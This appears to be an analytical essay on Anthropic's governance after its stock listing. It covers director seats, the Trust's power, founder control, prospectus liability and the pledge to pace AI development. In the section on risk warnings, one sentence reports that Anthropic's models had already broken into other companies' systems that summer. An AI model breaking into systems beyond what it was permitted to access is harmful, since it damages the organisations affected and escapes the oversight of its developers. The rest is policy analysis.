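| How directors get their seats | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Common stockholders elect them | 2 | 3, in a general vote where the founders hold 50.1% |
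| Preferred investors elect them | 1 | 0 |
| The Trust elects them | 4 | 3 |
| The Trust nominates and a board committee approves | 0 | 1 |

The list helps settle who made up the Trust's majority in April 2026. Loops includes Chris Liddell, Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan among the Trust's directors, and both Amodeis among those elected by common stockholders. This supports Ewan Kingston's first guess, that Liddell was the fourth Trust appointee, over his later one. The seat Jay Kreps left in May was still empty in October.

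Anthropic tells investors that the Class T directors "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of its board. That is correct if the seventh director counts as a Class T director. But the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, and the founders can fill another three. The seventh director therefore has the deciding vote whenever the Trust's three directors disagree with the founders' three.

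Suppose the three directors elected by the Trust want to delay a model and the three elected by the founders want to release it. If the seventh director favors a delay, a motion to delay passes four to three. If the committee has rejected the Trust's candidates and the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied. Under the certificate that loops studied, the chief executive could break a tie. If that rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei would decide.

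The committee's power to refuse a candidate has a reasonable purpose, since it could stop the trustees from choosing someone unqualified or hostile to the company. But it also gives the trustees a reason to nominate someone the existing directors like. The trustees would face the same problem if they wanted to remove a seventh director who usually sided with managers, because the committee would have to approve the replacement too.

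Much therefore depends on who sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", where one person or group holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. Anthropic says it qualifies because the Trust can elect most of the board. KSL reports that the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and corporate governance committee.

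If this committee has to approve the seventh director, a senior manager will help decide whether the Trust gets its majority. She would have only one vote, and independent colleagues could overrule her. But Anthropic obtained the exemption because the Trust can choose directors, and used it to give a manager more influence over that choice.

A majority of Anthropic's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express. The compensation committee could affect safety considerably, because it can reward executives for testing carefully or for releasing on schedule.

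According to loops, the Trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. They can question a release and take their concerns to the full board, but unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they have no right under Anthropic's safety policy to halt it.

Some directors elected by the Trust also have money in the company. Hastings held 9,410 shares through restricted stock, worth about $780,000 at the listing price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in stock. Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of stock. These sums are much smaller than the founders' stakes and may matter little to either man.

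### Who can change the Trust's powers

Under the thresholds AI Lab Watch published, the founders needed investors' support to change the Trust's rights. In the certificate in force just before the prospectus appeared, loops found no clause that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Loops presumed that the power to dissolve the Trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

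Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which carry votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. On this reading, the founders now need the agreement of employees instead of investors.

This safeguard's strength depends heavily on what share of employee votes is required. Mowshowitz names the coalition in his list of main conclusions but gives no percentage there. In a hypothetical case, employees have pledged 1 billion shares, 400 million of them from a few early recruits. If a simple majority is enough, the founders and these recruits need just over 100 million more votes. If the threshold is 75 percent, holders of just over 250 million votes can block the change. Weighting votes by gifts of stock favors people who joined early and received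 the most stock.

Employees have some advantages over investors in this role. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 staff know how its models behave and would notice if managers gave a false reason for weakening the Trust. People who have promised much of their wealth to charity may also care more about the company's purpose than a typical fund manager. They still have some financial interest in a higher share price, which would increase both what they keep and what their charities receive.

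Their main weakness is that they work for the founders. A dispute over a release at Anthropic might follow the same course as OpenAI's 2023 staff revolt, especially if the trustees could not publish the evidence that worried them. The founders could make their case to many colleagues, while the four current trustees have other careers and most of the staff don't know them.

Morley and colleagues' argument for a failsafe against wayward trustees still applies. Employees may be better judges of such a failure than investors, but a group led by the founders is a poor judge of whether the Trust has failed or merely become inconvenient to them.

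| Decision after the listing | Who can make it | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose three Class T directors | The Trust | Nobody, unless the Trust's powers change |
| Fill the seventh seat | The Trust and a board committee together | Either of them |
| Choose the other three directors | Four of the seven founders | No group of outside shareholders |
| Sell the company | A majority of the board and of the general vote | Four directors, or four founders |
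| Change the Trust's powers | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Either group, by refusing |

If changing the Trust's powers means amending the certificate, Delaware law also requires a board resolution. The seventh director might then decide whether the proposal goes to the founders and employees for a vote.

### Protection from investors and from managers

Anthropic argues that the founders and the Trust together protect its mission from market pressure. It calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The structure makes an unwanted takeover very difficult. A bidder that bought every Class A share would have 49.9 percent of the general vote and could not elect any directors while the founders stayed united. Someone who won over all the trustees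 would get three seats but would still need the committee's approval for a fourth.

Anthropic has also planned for losing the Class T share. KSL reports that if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weaker than it appears, because the new holder could choose directors who gave that purpose little weight.

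Critics see the founders' vote as a retreat from the idea behind the Trust. The people who control Founder LLC include Anthropic's chief executive, president, chief compute officer, chief science officer and chief architect. They train the models and help decide whether to release them, and the Trust was supposed to give someone else some control over those decisions. Protos objects that no shareholder vote can change the founders' stewardship, so the public must take it on faith. Anthropic's purpose is worded so broadly that it would rarely restrain them either.

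Founder control can also block shareholders who want more caution. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, The Straits Times reports. At Anthropic, four founders could likewise defeat a shareholder proposal for stricter testing, even if every other shareholder supported it.

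There is some reason to trust Anthropic's founders more than this comparison suggests. They left OpenAI together in 2020, all seven are still at the company, and because they share one vote equally, it is harder for any of them to act alone. But their long friendship also makes them less likely to split over a release, and outside shareholders have real influence only when the founders split. The listing does far more to protect Anthropic's managers from investors than to protect the public from the managers' mistakes.

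### The prospectus as a public report

A prospectus differs from a system card or a Risk Report because investors can recover money if it is wrong. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated or omitted an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. As Anthropic notes on the prospectus's cover, the SEC does not vouch for its accuracy, so private lawsuits provide much of the enforcement.

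If Anthropic had made a false statement about its safety tests and the share price fell from $83 to $73 when the truth came out, buyers of 980 million shares could claim up to $9.8 billion, nearly 10,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A company that stood to gain $2 billion from such a statement would break even if it had about a 20 percent chance of having to pay that amount. In practice the claims would be smaller, because buyers must show that their shares came from the offering and the company can argue that other news caused part of the fall.

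This liability covers false statements and does not make every intention in the prospectus a binding promise. If Anthropic truthfully described its testing in October and cut it back in March, the prospectus would not have been false when the shares were sold. In the reports it must now file every quarter, the company would have to avoid misleading investors about the change. To win damages over those reports, shareholders generally have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. Claims over the prospectus expire no later than three years after the offering.

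Anthropic also gave itself a good deal of protection by warning investors about the risks. It told them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit reports. It also warned that competitive pressure, the loss of senior staff or rapid growth could draw it away from its mission and damage its culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. If shareholders lose money because Anthropic withholds a model, or complain that it gave in to its rivals, the company can point to these warnings.

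Courts generally reject claims over a forecast if the company accompanied it with specific warnings. Warnings offer less protection when they describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for leaving its general security warnings unchanged after it discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. Anthropic therefore had to be careful in describing the risk that its models could break into other companies' systems, because they had already done so that summer. Securities law is most useful to outsiders in such cases, because it pushes a company to admit what has gone wrong.

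The law protects people who buy shares, and their interests can differ sharply from the public's. Suppose Anthropic hid from investors that it had skipped a test, released the model early and earned an extra $2 billion. If the share price rose and stayed high, the buyers would have no loss to recover, even if the model had exposed millions of people to a small risk of serious harm. Anyone injured by the model would need a different legal claim. The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over the duty to balance interests, but Delaware's protections for directors still apply.

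### The pledge to pace development

On the day the shares began trading, Dario Amodei pledged to pace the development of AI. He had called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. Of these three proposals, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators without waiting for others to act.

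The prospectus keeps to the same limit. Mowshowitz reads it as ruling out any other pacing by Anthropic alone, and thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also says recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. A serious effort to pace development would probably have to slow that work first.

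The two positions are consistent if Amodei meant that Anthropic would slow down only together with its competitors. An investor who thought he meant that Anthropic might slow down alone could reasonably be surprised by the prospectus. Where his statements and the prospectus seem to differ, the prospectus is the better guide to what the company expects to do, because errors in it would cost the company more. A chief executive's statement of intention is legally false only if he did not have that intention when he spoke, and four other founders could outvote Amodei on any question that reached Founder LLC.

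Slowing down together would cost each company much less than slowing down alone, so a promise to do it is easier to keep. Suppose a three-month delay costs Anthropic $2 billion if customers can switch to a rival, but $300 million if every leading developer waits. If breaking the promise has an expected cost of $1 billion, Anthropic has a financial reason to keep a promise to delay jointly but break a promise to delay alone. A joint agreement is hard to reach, however, because each developer can sincerely promise to slow down when the others do, and all of them can continue at full speed without breaking that promise.

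Waiting could also hurt Anthropic more than its $131 billion in cash and short-term investments might suggest. Newmoney reports that the company has committed more than $800 billion to data centers and computing infrastructure, a broader total than the $450 billion of cloud agreements in earlier press accounts. Five customers provided a quarter of its revenue of more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an average of at least $1.6 billion each, so losing even one to a faster rival would be expensive.

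### What the share sale shows about cost

Investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in Anthropic after it told them they would have almost no control and that it might put its mission ahead of their returns. At $83 a share, the company was worth roughly $1.4 trillion. These safeguards therefore do not prevent a leading AI company from raising very large sums. OpenAI had expressed concern that they would when it asked to change its own structure.

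The sale is much weaker evidence that the safeguards cost little, partly because investors are used to founder control. Lichtenberg reports that Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41 percent of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, up from about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with such structures beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years as public companies, while those with a single class fell 2.4 points behind. Buyers may have seen the founders' vote as an advantage and given little thought to the Trust.

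Investors may also have expected the safeguards never to cost them anything. If they saw a 5 percent chance that the Trust or the founders would one day make a safety decision that destroyed a fifth of Anthropic's value, the expected cost would be 1 percent, or about $14 billion for the whole company. Without that risk, the shares would have been worth about $83.84 instead of $83, and nobody could detect an 84-cent difference in the price of a new stock. A small discount for the safeguards could mean that caution is inexpensive or that investors don't expect much caution.

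The listing creates a way to tell these apart. If Anthropic announces it is holding back a finished model for safety reasons, the share price will show within hours what investors think the decision costs. A steep fall would suggest they had not expected the company to do it. The founders could ignore the fall in any shareholder vote, but they would still have to deal with rivals offering jobs to employees whose savings had shrunk.
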